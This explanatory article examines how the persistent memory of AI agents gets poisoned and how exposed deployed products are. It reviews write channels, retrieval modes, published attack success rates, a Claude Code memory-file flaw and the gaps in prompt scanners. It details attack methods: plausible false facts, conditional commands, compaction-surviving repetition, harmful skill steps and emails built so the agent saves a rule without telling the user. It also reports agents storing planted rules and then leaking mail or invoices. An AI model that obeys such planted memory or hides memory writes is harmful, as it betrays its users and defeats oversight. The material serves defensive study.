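# Keeping the persistent memory of AI agents trustworthy: provenance, quarantine, scanning and repair by replay

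## What agents keep between sessions and how it is corrupted

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a file editor and using what they return, until it has an answer or has finished the job. The model only receives and produces text, so software around it, called the harness, calls the model, runs the tools, passes back the results and determines when to stop (Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* has much the same definition). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* counts the harness and model together as the agent. This definition suits a discussion of memory, because the model usually chooses what to write down, while the harness controls where the note is stored and when the model sees it again.

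A model generates text from its training and its context, which Anthropic defines as the set of tokens (words and pieces of words) supplied to the model at that moment. The context window is the maximum context the model can take, and it has to hold the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages and everything the tools have returned. Each new session starts with a fresh window, so without another way to keep information, the agent would have to relearn its user's preferences and projects every time.

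Persistent memory, which is anything an agent stores in one session and can load in a later one, fills that gap. The storage is often very simple. Hermes Agent, a personal agent from the developer Nous Research, keeps two text files, according to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*. One holds up to 2,200 characters of the agent's own notes, and the other holds up to 1,375 characters about the user. OpenClaw, a widely used open-source assistant, also writes ordinary text files, which OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes as everything the model remembers. A person can open and read these files but often can't tell where a given line came from, and most problems start with that missing information.

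Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide what persists into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, such as a preference, a company policy or the operating system on a server. Experience memory holds records of past tasks, with what the agent did and how it turned out, so that the agent can repeat what worked. Procedural memory holds skills: stored steps, sometimes with code, that the agent loads when a matching task comes up. Summaries cut across all three, since one paragraph about a long session may contain a fact, an outcome and an instruction. Skills are the most valuable target, because an agent carries out a skill, whereas it only takes a fact into account. (People also share skills with one another, which makes them a supply-chain risk as well.)

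### One false fact, from a web page to an answer

Suppose a user asks an agent why the office Wi-Fi keeps dropping. The agent opens a network administration page with a passage that describes re-entering your password at a specific outside address as a normal way to stay connected. The passage contains no instructions to the agent and doesn't mention memory. Dash and colleagues use a similar document to illustrate what they call a weak-signal attack, which is worded just like a genuine help page.

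The agent answers the question, perhaps without using the passage at all. But its system prompt includes an instruction to keep useful facts about the user's environment, and the passage looks like one, so the agent saves a line saying that this is how the office network works. The line is stored among the agent's own notes, with no record that the claim came from a stranger's website.

The stored line may then have no effect for weeks. The session ends, the user asks about invoices and travel, and the page's owner may take the page down. The attacker does nothing more after publishing it. When the connection drops again and the user asks what to do, the stored line enters the context, and the agent sends the user to the attacker's address because it treats the line as known office policy.

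Researchers have already driven agents down this route. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an earlier project, Zombie Agents, in which web-searching agents read malicious pages and stored instructions that changed their behaviour on retrieval. For Dash and colleagues the attacker has to achieve three things: the agent must write to memory during normal work, it must write what the attacker wants, and a later session must retrieve the entry and be swayed by it. The write success rate is the share of attacks that manage the first two. The later-influence rate is the share of those stored attacks that go on to manage the third. (Dash and colleagues call the first of these the attack success rate, a name that other papers keep for the final wrong action, so figures from different papers need some care.)

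Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for poisoned memory, write the same story as a loop with two functions. Before session *t*, a retrieval function ρ picks out context from the memory that the previous session left behind, given the user's request *x*:

*c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

After the session, an update function *U* works the record τ of that session into memory:

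*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, τₜ)

The attacker adds text once, to a single tool result in a single session. That text becomes part of the session's record, and from then on it can act only through *M*. (Real products also write in the middle of a session, but the logic is the same.)

The loop can turn one bad entry into several. When the agent advises the user to sign in at the false address, that advice becomes part of a new session record, and *U* may turn it into a second entry about how the agent fixed the connection. Deleting the first entry may then leave the second in place. Yang and colleagues call the survival of the original entry persistence, and the appearance of the poison in new or rewritten entries propagation. Their test harness leaves retrieved memories out of the record it writes back, so that old notes aren't simply copied, but propagation still occurs because the agent's own actions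 and answers carry the content back in.

### Four ways into memory

The false fact entered memory because the agent judged it worth keeping. Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels by what triggers the write and what determines the stored content, not by the kind of document involved.

| Channel | What triggers the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | An instruction to remember something | The instruction itself, which the agent stores as given |
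| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any text that arrives during a task | The model's judgment of whether the text fits the policy |
| Compaction | A system event, such as a full context window or the end of a session | The compaction prompt together with the model's summarising |
| Experience into skill | The course of the work: a new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user, a success | The agent's judgment that the procedure is worth reusing |

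Users routinely rely on the explicit channel. When someone asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to remember which package manager a project uses, it saves a note. But a model processes its whole context as one sequence of tokens, with no structural mark separating instructions from data. A sentence in an email phrased as a request to remember something can therefore trigger the same write as a request the user typed.

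The false statement about the office network enters memory through the agent's standing policy on what to save, so it matters a good deal how loose that policy is. Dash and colleagues found that OpenClaw's system prompt set no firm boundary on what counted as relevant or important information to save. Nous Research is more specific and tells Hermes to save preferences, facts about the environment, corrections, conventions and completed work without being asked. That list is reasonable for a useful assistant, though the false statement still fits it. Hermes checks new entries for known attack patterns before saving them, but a plain false statement need not contain one.

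Compaction is a write channel that replaces a long session history with a summary so that the agent can carry on. Outsiders have some influence over when it happens, because the text an agent reads uses up its context window, and a long enough document can fill the window while a harmful passage is still inside. A summariser also tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a claim that appears several times in different words has a better chance of surviving. By default, OpenClaw runs a silent turn just before compaction that reminds the agent to save important context to its notes. Dash and colleagues describe Hermes's 2,200-character memory limit as a compaction threshold, but according to Nous Research's current documentation, memory does not compact automatically. A write that would exceed the limit fails, and the agent has to merge or remove entries before trying again. In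 both systems a model ends up rewriting old notes to save space, and it may well drop the detail that would have shown where a note came from.

The fourth channel turns finished work into a skill. Unlike the standing policy, it is triggered by how the task went, regardless of the content of the text the agent read. If the user asks for a skill, Dash and colleagues count that as an explicit instruction. An attacker who adds one step to an otherwise sensible procedure can get that step saved in the skill. If the agent also refines its skills, it counts each run without an error as confirmation, and later revisions build on the bad step. After a turn, Hermes runs a background review that may save a memory or update a skill. Users can require approval for memory writes, but that setting is off by default.

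Some newer products don't fit neatly into these four channels. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with saved memories, which depended on strong cues such as a request to remember. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and builds up a picture of the user without any request. In June 2026 it began to roll out a much stronger version, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*. OpenClaw runs a scheduled process, also called dreaming, that promotes material from daily notes into long-term memory but excludes untrusted material. Compaction is probably the closest of the four channels, since a system event starts the write and a model writes the summary. But this kind of process can draw on many conversations, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists connected apps among ChatGPT's sources, including Gmail, which holds a lot of text written by strangers.

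### Loading memory whole, or searching it

A stored entry has no effect until it enters the context again, which happens in two main ways. The harness can load the whole memory file at the start of every session, as Hermes does when it copies its two files into the system prompt as a frozen snapshot. Alternatively, the agent can search its memory when it needs something, and the harness returns the entries that best match the query.

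The difference matters to an attacker because a snapshot puts the false network fact in the context of every session, including those about invoices, while search retrieves it only when someone asks about something similar. Dash and colleagues think this explains much of the gap they found between the two agents, where the later-influence rate averaged 64.7% on Hermes and 17.4% on OpenClaw, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Their explanation is plausible, but the two products also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap is due to the reading method.

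OpenClaw and Hermes now both combine memory that is loaded automatically with memory that is searched. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the harness loads the long-term memory file and the user profile at the start of a session, but skips either file if its records mark that file as untrusted. It leaves older daily notes to search. Dash and colleagues, by contrast, describe OpenClaw as reading memory only through its search tool. Hermes can also search all its past conversations. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and the model opens the more detailed topic files on demand. Whether an entry is loaded automatically therefore depends on which part of memory it is in.

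When an agent retrieves memories by search, a bad entry is hard to find by testing because the tester has to ask about the right subject. When the agent loads a snapshot of its memory instead, a bad entry is easy to see but slow to remove. Nous Research explains that a change to the memory files reaches the system prompt only when the next session starts, so deleting a bad line from a file doesn't remove it from the running session. On chat platforms such as Telegram, that session can last for weeks, because Hermes treats a conversation as one continuous session even across restarts.

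### Poisoning, prompt injection and honest mistakes

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were the user's instruction. Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into persistent memory so that it affects later sessions. The two overlap, as an example from Yang and colleagues shows. An email contains an instruction, disguised as the user's preference, to forward outgoing invoices to an outside address. If an agent without memory follows the instruction, it may leak one invoice. An agent with memory may store the preference and apply it to every later invoice, even after the email has left the context.

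In this case, an injection poisoned the memory. But injection can also happen to an agent with no memory, and text that doesn't look like an instruction can poison memory, as with the network fact. Dash and colleagues call injection and poisoning fundamentally different. That seems a bit strong given how often injections are used to poison memory, but the two do differ in practice. An ordinary injection has to be in the context each time it acts, while poisoning needs only one successful write to memory. After that, removing the original email or web page no longer helps.

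Memory can also go wrong without an attacker. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, separate outside threats such as poisoning from drift that arises inside the system. Facts shift a little each time a model summarises a summary, habits that worked badly become routine, and an agent may store something it made up. They argue that mistakes accumulate in memory that an agent keeps rewriting, whereas a mistake in a fixed document collection affects only one retrieval. A summary can also drop the one date or identifier a later action needs and still score well on tests of general recall, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of persistent memory.

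The most familiar of these failures is staleness, where a note was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is. In OpenAI's example, a user mentions being in Singapore and asks where to eat that night, and the assistant keeps suggesting restaurants in Singapore after the user has gone home. ChatGPT's newer memory revises its notes as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. This is a sensible fix, but rewriting notes is also how drift gets in.

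These cases can look identical in the memory file. A false line about the network might come from an attack, a misreading or last year's policy. The cases differ in who or what supplied the content and what has happened to it since. Ding and colleagues stress that filtering the current prompt repairs none of them, because the fault is already in storage.

### What integrity means for memory

Integrity is a more workable standard for trustworthy memory than truth alone, because nobody can check every note against the world. An entry has integrity when its content is authentic, its source is known, it has only the authority that someone entitled to do so gave it, and the operator can withdraw it. These four conditions draw mainly on three of the six axes along which Ding and colleagues examine stored items: authority, provenance and recoverability (the others are scope, mutability and actionability).

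Content is authentic if it is what its stated source supplied, or a faithful summary of it. Authentic content can still be false. A note that a certain web page recommends re-entering passwords would be an authentic record of a false claim, and fairly harmless. The note that the agent saved presents the claim as office policy, though nobody in the office set that policy. The note also doesn't record its source, because the agent kept the statement but not the page it came from. Keeping a statement linked to its source through every later rewrite is itself a hard problem.

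Memory can also carry authority, which is easier to overlook. Ding and colleagues note that a stored preference can silently fill in the settings of a tool call, and that a saved credential can go on granting access after the user meant it to lapse. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats memory as context and that nothing enforces it, so anyone who needs to block an action should use a hook, a script that the harness runs regardless of what the model decides. OpenClaw also warns that memory can record an approval but cannot enforce a policy. Controls such as hooks can stop forbidden actions, but they are less effective against a note that leads the model to do something the rules allow, which usually includes giving a user a web address.

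Withdrawal means removing an entry from use together with whatever the agent derived from it. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent state and found that the research focused more on accumulating and retrieving it than on governing, recovering or giving it up. Even simple removal can be awkward in existing products. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the original chat, then look for the same information in the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps.

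## Estimating how exposed a deployed product is

An attack on an agent's memory has to get through several steps, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

P(success) = P(read) × P(stored | read) × P(influence | stored)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(read) is the chance that the agent comes across hostile text, which depends on its connections to the outside world. The other two factors are the write success rate and the later-influence rate. The amount of harm depends on what the agent may do without asking anyone. Someone responsible for an agent therefore needs to know what it reads, what it saves unprompted, how it loads its memory and which actions it may take.

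Researchers measure the last two factors by giving an agent hostile text and observing how it responds. This sets P(read) to 1, so the rates below apply to an agent that an attacker has already reached. They are far higher than an ordinary user's risk on a typical day.

### The same model in two agents

Dash and colleagues compared OpenClaw and Hermes, running both agents on GPT-OSS-120B with default settings, using a benchmark of 3,240 test cases that covers six kinds of attack. After each attack, they looked for the planted content in memory, then asked a related question in a new session. The later-influence rate covers only stored attacks, so multiplying it by the write success rate for the same kind of attack gives the share of all attempts that were stored and then influenced the later answer.

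| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: stored × influence | OpenClaw: both | Hermes: stored × influence | Hermes: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember something | 18.25% × 44.23% | 8% | 42.67% × 86.33% | 37% |
| Conditional command, which takes effect when the user gives an ordinary reply | 67.89% × 13.79% | 9% | 76.00% × 92.76% | 70% |
| Repeated claim that survives compaction | 45.10% × 11.31% | 5% | 85.17% × 69.86% | 60% |
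| Plausible false fact | 8.33% × 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% × 42.12% | 27% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.67% × 11.72% | 4% | 73.33% × 35.45% | 26% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% × 61.67% | 36% |

For conditional commands, the two agents store the planted content about equally often, and nearly all of the gap between 9% and 70% comes from how often the stored content later influences the agent. That fits the difference between Hermes's automatic snapshot and OpenClaw's search. For plausible false facts, such as the invented Wi-Fi policy described earlier, the agents also differ widely in how often they store the content. Dash and colleagues attribute this to Hermes's more permissive instructions on what to save.

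A test that counts only writes to memory can mislead. OpenClaw stored conditional commands nearly four times as often as explicit ones, but the two kinds of attack were about equally successful in the end. The few explicit commands it did store had much more influence later.

These numbers come from one model, and another might save hostile text to memory or obey it more readily. For email, Slack and web tasks, Dash and colleagues also supplied the hostile text as a block labelled untrusted, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool. OpenClaw now loads its long-term memory file automatically, so the low rates at which its saved text influenced later behaviour may no longer hold. Yang and colleagues also found that memory systems differ substantially in retrieval and in how they affect behaviour. A rate taken from another product, or from an older version of the same one, is therefore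 a guess.

A low rate per attempt also gives limited comfort, since publishing another web page costs an attacker very little. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.5% per attempt, a hundred hostile pages give about a 39% chance. (Attempts on the same agent probably aren't fully independent, so the true figure could be lower.)

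### What the agent reads and what it saves

Attackers most often reach an assistant's memory through outside documents. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in setups that imitate the assistants built on them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In each test, a user asks about a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code. An attacker has added text that leads the assistant to save a false memory about the user. The paper calls this sleeper memory poisoning, because the memory lies dormant until a later conversation touches on its subject.

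The study used 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a planted memory. In 500 of them the memory concerned what the assistant says or believes, and in the other 200 it concerned actions, such as handling files or running code. The table gives write success for both groups when the assistant manages its own memory. The last two columns cover only the action group and show how often a related request brought the memory up in a new session, and how often the agent then acted on it.

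| Model | Belief or preference stored | Action rule stored | Action rule retrieved | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

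Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets nearly all of its protection from rarely storing harmful rules about actions. When it had such a rule in its context, it followed it 60% of the time. Multiplying its action rates for the three stages gives about 4%, and the same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives about 79%. These products are only approximate because Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage on its own set of cases. When they ran the stages together on related requests, the highest rate for any model was 66%.

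How often planted memories are stored depends on the setup as well as the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer when the researchers moved it from a ChatGPT-style setup to ones modelled on Claude and Gemini, which present documents and memory tools differently. Sonnet stayed fairly resistant to action rules even in more permissive setups, and the researchers think its safety training may be the reason. Using a separate memory manager, a program that monitors the conversation and selects what to keep, also lowered the rates. For action rules, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 91.5% to 46.5%, but DeepSeek's fell only from 88.5% to 82.5%.

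The researchers also tried some of the successful attacks by hand on the live websites. ChatGPT stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, Claude in 24 of 25 and Kimi in 22 of 25. They did not test Gemini this way. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, these figures don't estimate how often a new attack would succeed. They do show that the weakness exists in the live products as well as in the imitations.

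An attacker can reach an agent more easily by email than through a document, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, limited their attacker to a single message in an inbox of ordinary mail, with no way to query the agent or see how it reacted. They trained a model to write the message. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of it in its visible reply, and behaved differently in a later session.

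Agents were more exposed when a scheduler started the inbox check in the background, where the user often sees no message, than when a user asked for it. Over 56 test cases, 87.5% of attacks met all three conditions in background runs on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, compared with 75.0% when a user asked for the check. On the Claude Code SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%.

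These rates look somewhat worse than they should because of how the cases were selected. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 false memories, inserted each one directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that produced the harmful behaviour. The 56 test cases come from those 108, so the benchmark leaves out memories that the agent would have stored but not acted on.

They also added a line to the user's request asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw, attack success by the three-part standard dropped from 75.0% to 1.8%, mostly because the agent now mentioned the write. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory changed its later behaviour in 48.2%. The request is worth making, but it helps only users who read the report and delete the entry.

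Both studies found that attack success depends heavily on the attacker's effort. In the email tests, five simple handwritten attacks never succeeded from start to finish on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. In the document tests, a basic attack hidden in a fake user review got a false belief or preference into GPT-5.5's own memory 4.2% of the time, while text produced by an automated search did so 99.8% of the time. A vendor's report of a near-zero success rate for a few obvious attacks is therefore little evidence that its product is safe.

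Exposure also depends on the format of the material. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) hid a harmful rule in 360 otherwise ordinary documents, each built around a quiz question, and gave them to OpenClaw and Claude Code as plain text, PDFs or images. OpenClaw stored the rule from 99.4% of the text samples, 67.2% of the PDFs and 54.5% of the images. The rates for Claude Code were 91.4%, 61.9% and 47.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text goes straight into the task, while a PDF or an image usually needs a tool call, whose output the agent is more likely to treat as untrusted. If they're right, text that a user pastes into the conversation should be treated with more suspicion than it usually is.

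Both agents ran on two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-Max, but never on Claude. The Claude Code figures are therefore for Anthropic's harness running other companies' models, which isn't how most people use the product.

### How a stored entry comes back

Pulipaka and colleagues measured how much protection selective retrieval gives. Their memory manager retrieved harmful action rules for 94% to 98% of related requests, but for only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Even when an unrelated entry reaches the context, the model may ignore it.

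It also matters which file an entry ends up in. Dash and colleagues found an average of 17.4% on OpenClaw, while the background figures from Zhang and colleagues imply a later-influence rate of about 91% on the same agent. Zhang and colleagues used a different model and had already removed the memories that didn't work, which explains part of the difference. But they also trained their attack to favour the core files, which they say OpenClaw loads in every run, over daily notes that the agent has to search for. When estimating exposure, it's worth listing every file that loads automatically and checking whether the agent can edit it while reading outside material.

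Ordinary use may dilute a poisoned memory entry, but an operator can't count on it. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Huang and colleagues put five harmless question-and-answer tasks between the poisoning and the request that would trigger it. They concluded that the attack showed no general steady decay, though all eight combinations of agent and task ended below their starting rate. The drops varied widely. Calendar leaks on Claude Code went from 96.7% to 93.3%, a difference of probably one run in thirty, while email leaks on OpenClaw went from 36.7% to 10.0%.

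### When correct memories get in the way

Dilution is the central issue in a dispute over MINJA, an attack that Shen Dong and colleagues published in 2025. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory several people share, and plants false records by asking the agent questions, with no need for a hostile document. Dong and colleagues reported that over 95% of their attempts got false records into memory, and that on most datasets over 70% led to the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

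Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, suspected that an almost empty memory had made the attack too easy. They repeated it on an agent that answers questions about hospital records, trying to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asked about another. They used 50 variants, all on the same pair of patients. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. After they added six correct entries, the success rates fell to about 6% and 0%.

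The two models seem to have resisted the attack for different reasons. The agent retrieved the three stored entries most similar to the question, and with GPT-4o-mini these were often correct entries rather than false ones. With Llama, the agent nearly always retrieved the false entries, but the model followed the pattern of the correct ones. When the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three, the attack's success rates rose back to 38% and 27%.

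Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be harder still in a real hospital, where memory might hold millions of records. This seems right for a patient whom staff often ask about, but less so for a new one. Only two of the six added entries concerned the patient under attack, and it was probably mainly those two that crowded out the false entries. The agent measured similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, which is cruder than the search by meaning that many products use. Pulipaka and colleagues also mixed their planted memories with harmless ones, and the planted ones still came up for nearly every related request. Correct memories protect an agent much less on new subjects than on those its memory already covers well.

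Sunil and colleagues also tested two defences together. One moderates the model's inputs and outputs. The other gives each candidate entry a trust score before storage and checks the score again, discounted for age, before retrieval. The same model served as both agent and judge, and the scores were a poor guide to whether an entry was safe. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned. The check before retrieval would have removed none of them, because it relied on the same scores.

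### What the agent may do

A stored instruction to forward email is harmless in an agent that can't send email. Leong (2026, *Injection-Execution Dissociation*) tested 29 models in a simulated office where a planted compliance rule required copying all outgoing mail to an attacker. The user first asked the agent to find and save compliance rules. This made storage easy, so the test depended more on what the agent did afterwards.

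When the later request asked only for a draft, GPT-5.4 leaked nothing in 40 runs, but it hardly sent any email either, so this was little evidence that it would decline to follow a bad rule it had stored. When Leong supplied the content and asked it to send the message, it leaked in 20 of 20 runs. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also leaked nothing in 40 runs each, leaked in 5 and 6 of 20 runs in this second test. A safety test therefore has to give the agent a real opportunity to take the harmful action, with the permissions it will have when deployed.

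Having a person send the messages is one of the easier ways to reduce exposure, provided the person checks the list of recipients. Newer models don't reliably prevent leaks. GPT-5 leaked in 1 run of 10 and its successor GPT-5.1 in 10 of 10, so an operator should repeat the tests after changing the model.

Many operators will try the easier step of adding a warning to the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested one in their calendar scenario, where the planted rule makes the agent add a stranger to every new event. They instructed the agent not to save rules from outside sources unless the user confirmed them, and to ask for confirmation before acting on a stored rule in a way that might disclose information.

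The part about saving worked well for PDFs and images. On Claude Code, the share of PDFs that got the rule stored fell from 83.3% to 6.7%, and on OpenClaw from 53.3% to zero. It was much weaker for plain text, where Claude Code still stored the rule 84.4% of the time and OpenClaw 66.7%. Once the rule was in memory, the warning did almost nothing. Later leaks stayed at 96.7% on Claude Code and went from 97.8% to 96.7% on OpenClaw. (The main results list 87.8% for that OpenClaw scenario without the warning, so the starting figure is a little uncertain.)

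Huang and colleagues don't explain why the second part failed. A likely reason is the missing record of sources. Telling a model to distrust rules from outside doesn't help much if it can't identify them.

More careful wording can lower the write rate further, but the benefit depends on the model and on how the attacker responds. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to refine a defensive system prompt, which cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 stored false beliefs and preferences from 99.4% to zero. When they let the attack adapt to the new prompt, the rate rose only to 2.6%. On Kimi K2.6, the refined prompt lowered the rate to 6.2%, but the adapted attack raised it to 64.6%.

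### Other programs that can write to memory

All the attacks described so far persuade a model to write something to memory. Cisco found a flaw in Claude Code that let an attacker change the memory files directly. In Cisco's demonstration, a user asked Claude Code to set up a project from an untrusted repository. The agent noticed missing packages and offered to install them, and the user agreed. The package system lets a package run its own code during installation, and this code overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It also changed a global setting so that the attacker's text entered the context before each of the user's requests.

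At the time, Claude Code put the start of its memory files into the system prompt, where the model gave them a lot of weight. Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and the agent followed it on every request. When Cisco planted harmful content instead, the agent advised a user to keep a secret access key in shared source code and gave no warning.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of a machine and any script that runs as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This position is defensible, because an attacker who can run code on someone's computer can do plenty of damage without touching an AI agent. Memory, however, let one bad installation keep shaping the agent's advice in unrelated projects, even after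 restarts, through files that few people read.

The fix lowered the authority of a poisoned entry but did not stop other programs from writing one. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, a Cisco researcher says that the change was right for the path Cisco found, but that other tools may still trust their local files in the same way. Estimating exposure therefore means listing every program and person able to change the memory files, as well as what the agent itself might save.

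Shared memory enlarges that list. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, warned that a poisoned entry could spread to other users' conversations and to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a task. He gave no rate for this, but the risk follows fairly directly from the design of any system in which one person's session writes memory that another person's session reads, as in the hospital agent that Sunil and colleagues attacked.

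### What has happened outside laboratories

The best evidence of real attempts concerns marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts intended to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The usual method was a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in to request the summary and have the assistant remember the company as a trusted source.

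Microsoft counted attempts, so nobody knows how many of these recommendations ended up in memory or changed any advice. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours previously reported in its own Copilot. The attempts are very cheap to make, though, because free tools generate the buttons. The planted request also arrives in the user's input box after the user clicks, which makes it hard to separate the user's words from a stranger's. To look for past exposure, Microsoft recommends that organisations search their email and web logs for assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

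There is much less evidence of criminal use. In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT security company Conscia, judged that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations come from researchers (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). He saw the greatest risk in assistants that can both remember and act. His view fits the public record, but a successful attack would be easy to miss. The harmful action may come weeks after the memory is written, and an investigator who looks only at the later session will find an agent following what appears to be its user's preference.

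P(read) is currently probably small for a deliberate attack on a typical user and clearly above zero for unwanted marketing. It is also the factor that can change fastest, because it depends on attackers' interest and on which accounts people connect. The measured write and influence rates are already high enough for a single hostile email to matter. An agent that reads a public inbox on a timer, saves what it finds without approval and can send messages by itself should get defences first, even if nobody has yet tried to attack it.

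## Scanning prompts and why stored memory escapes it

The easiest defence to add to an exposed agent is a prompt scanner, a classifier or model that inspects text entering or leaving a model and flags likely attacks. Google and Microsoft offer scanners as cloud services, and Meta gives one away. Scanners stop some hostile text before an agent can save it. But they mostly look for attacks that arrive and take effect in the same request, whereas a poisoned memory is saved in one session and takes effect in another.

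### What a scanner receives

Google's Model Armor service inspects a user's prompt before an application's model receives it and the model's response before it reaches the user, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Its filters cover prompt injection, personal data, malicious web addresses and several kinds of offensive content. An operator can choose whether it logs or blocks problems, and can set the confidence level at which a filter flags content.

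According to Google Cloud's *Protect AI applications with Model Armor*, the application sends the prompt to Model Armor, gets back a result from each filter and uses its own logic to decide how to respond. Model Armor therefore checks only the text that the application sends. That text includes the agent's memory only if the developer wrote the application to include it.

Microsoft's equivalent, Prompt Shields, has one detector for users who try to bypass the model's rules and another for instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages. Microsoft runs the document detector on the user's input and on tool responses. Prompt Shields is one of the guardrails in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. For agents, these guardrails have four scanning points: the user's input, tool calls, tool responses and the final output. Microsoft lists no separate point for memory.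 OpenAI's agent-building kit similarly places guardrails at the input, at the output and around tool calls.

Foundry operators can also lose coverage without noticing. A guardrail assigned to an agent completely overrides the one on its model, so tool responses go unscanned unless the agent's guardrail includes controls for them. Both tool scanning points are still in preview, and the guardrails work only for agents built with Foundry's agent service.

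Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a small open model of the same name, which developers run themselves. The model takes a plain string and labels it benign or malicious. It can process only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words, so developers have to split longer text and scan each piece. Nothing in the input indicates whether the string came from the user, a stranger's email or the agent's own notes.

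Prompt Guard 2 does well within its scope. On Meta's own test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to override a model's safety rules, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts, according to *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of injection attacks on agents, it prevented 81.2% of attacks while reducing useful work by 3%. But AgentDojo measures only what happens within a single session, as Dash and colleagues point out, so it would count a defence as successful even if the agent saved the hostile text and obeyed it a week later.

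### Memory that never reaches the scanner

The false line about the office Wi-Fi could also be stored in an agent like Hermes that loads its memory as a snapshot. When the user asks why the connection has dropped, the application sends that question to the scanner, which correctly classifies it as harmless. The model then receives the question together with the stored line, which went from the disk into the context without being scanned.

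An agent that searches its memory may be better protected, because the results often come back as a tool response, which a scan of tool responses would cover. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for defenders who monitor an agent's log of tool calls. They can see a memory being read only if the read produces a logged call. Automatic loading doesn't produce one, but developers can have the harness log its own retrievals.

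Writes to memory can also bypass the scanner. The Claude Code flaw that Cisco found let planted text reach the memory files without passing through a prompt.

This gap comes from how developers connect scanners to agents, and they can close it. Microsoft describes an open standard, ACS, with eight points at which an operator's policy can intervene. At one of these, just before each model call, the policy covers the full context, which would include any memory the harness had loaded. The policy can allow the call, warn about it, deny it or escalate it.

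### One scan, and a context that comes later

Even when hostile text goes through a scanner, the scanner has to classify it when it arrives, but the harm depends on what the agent stores and what the user asks for weeks later.

An agent may store something different from the text that was scanned, so checking the original document does not check the memory. When Yang and colleagues trace poison through a memory system, they sort what was stored into four categories: an exact copy, a reworded version that keeps the meaning, a fragment that keeps only part of it, and no trace. *DriftGuard* (2026) also lists an attack called MemCollusion, which combines individually harmless fragments into something harmful. A scanner that examines each fragment separately could correctly pass them all and still miss the harmful combination.

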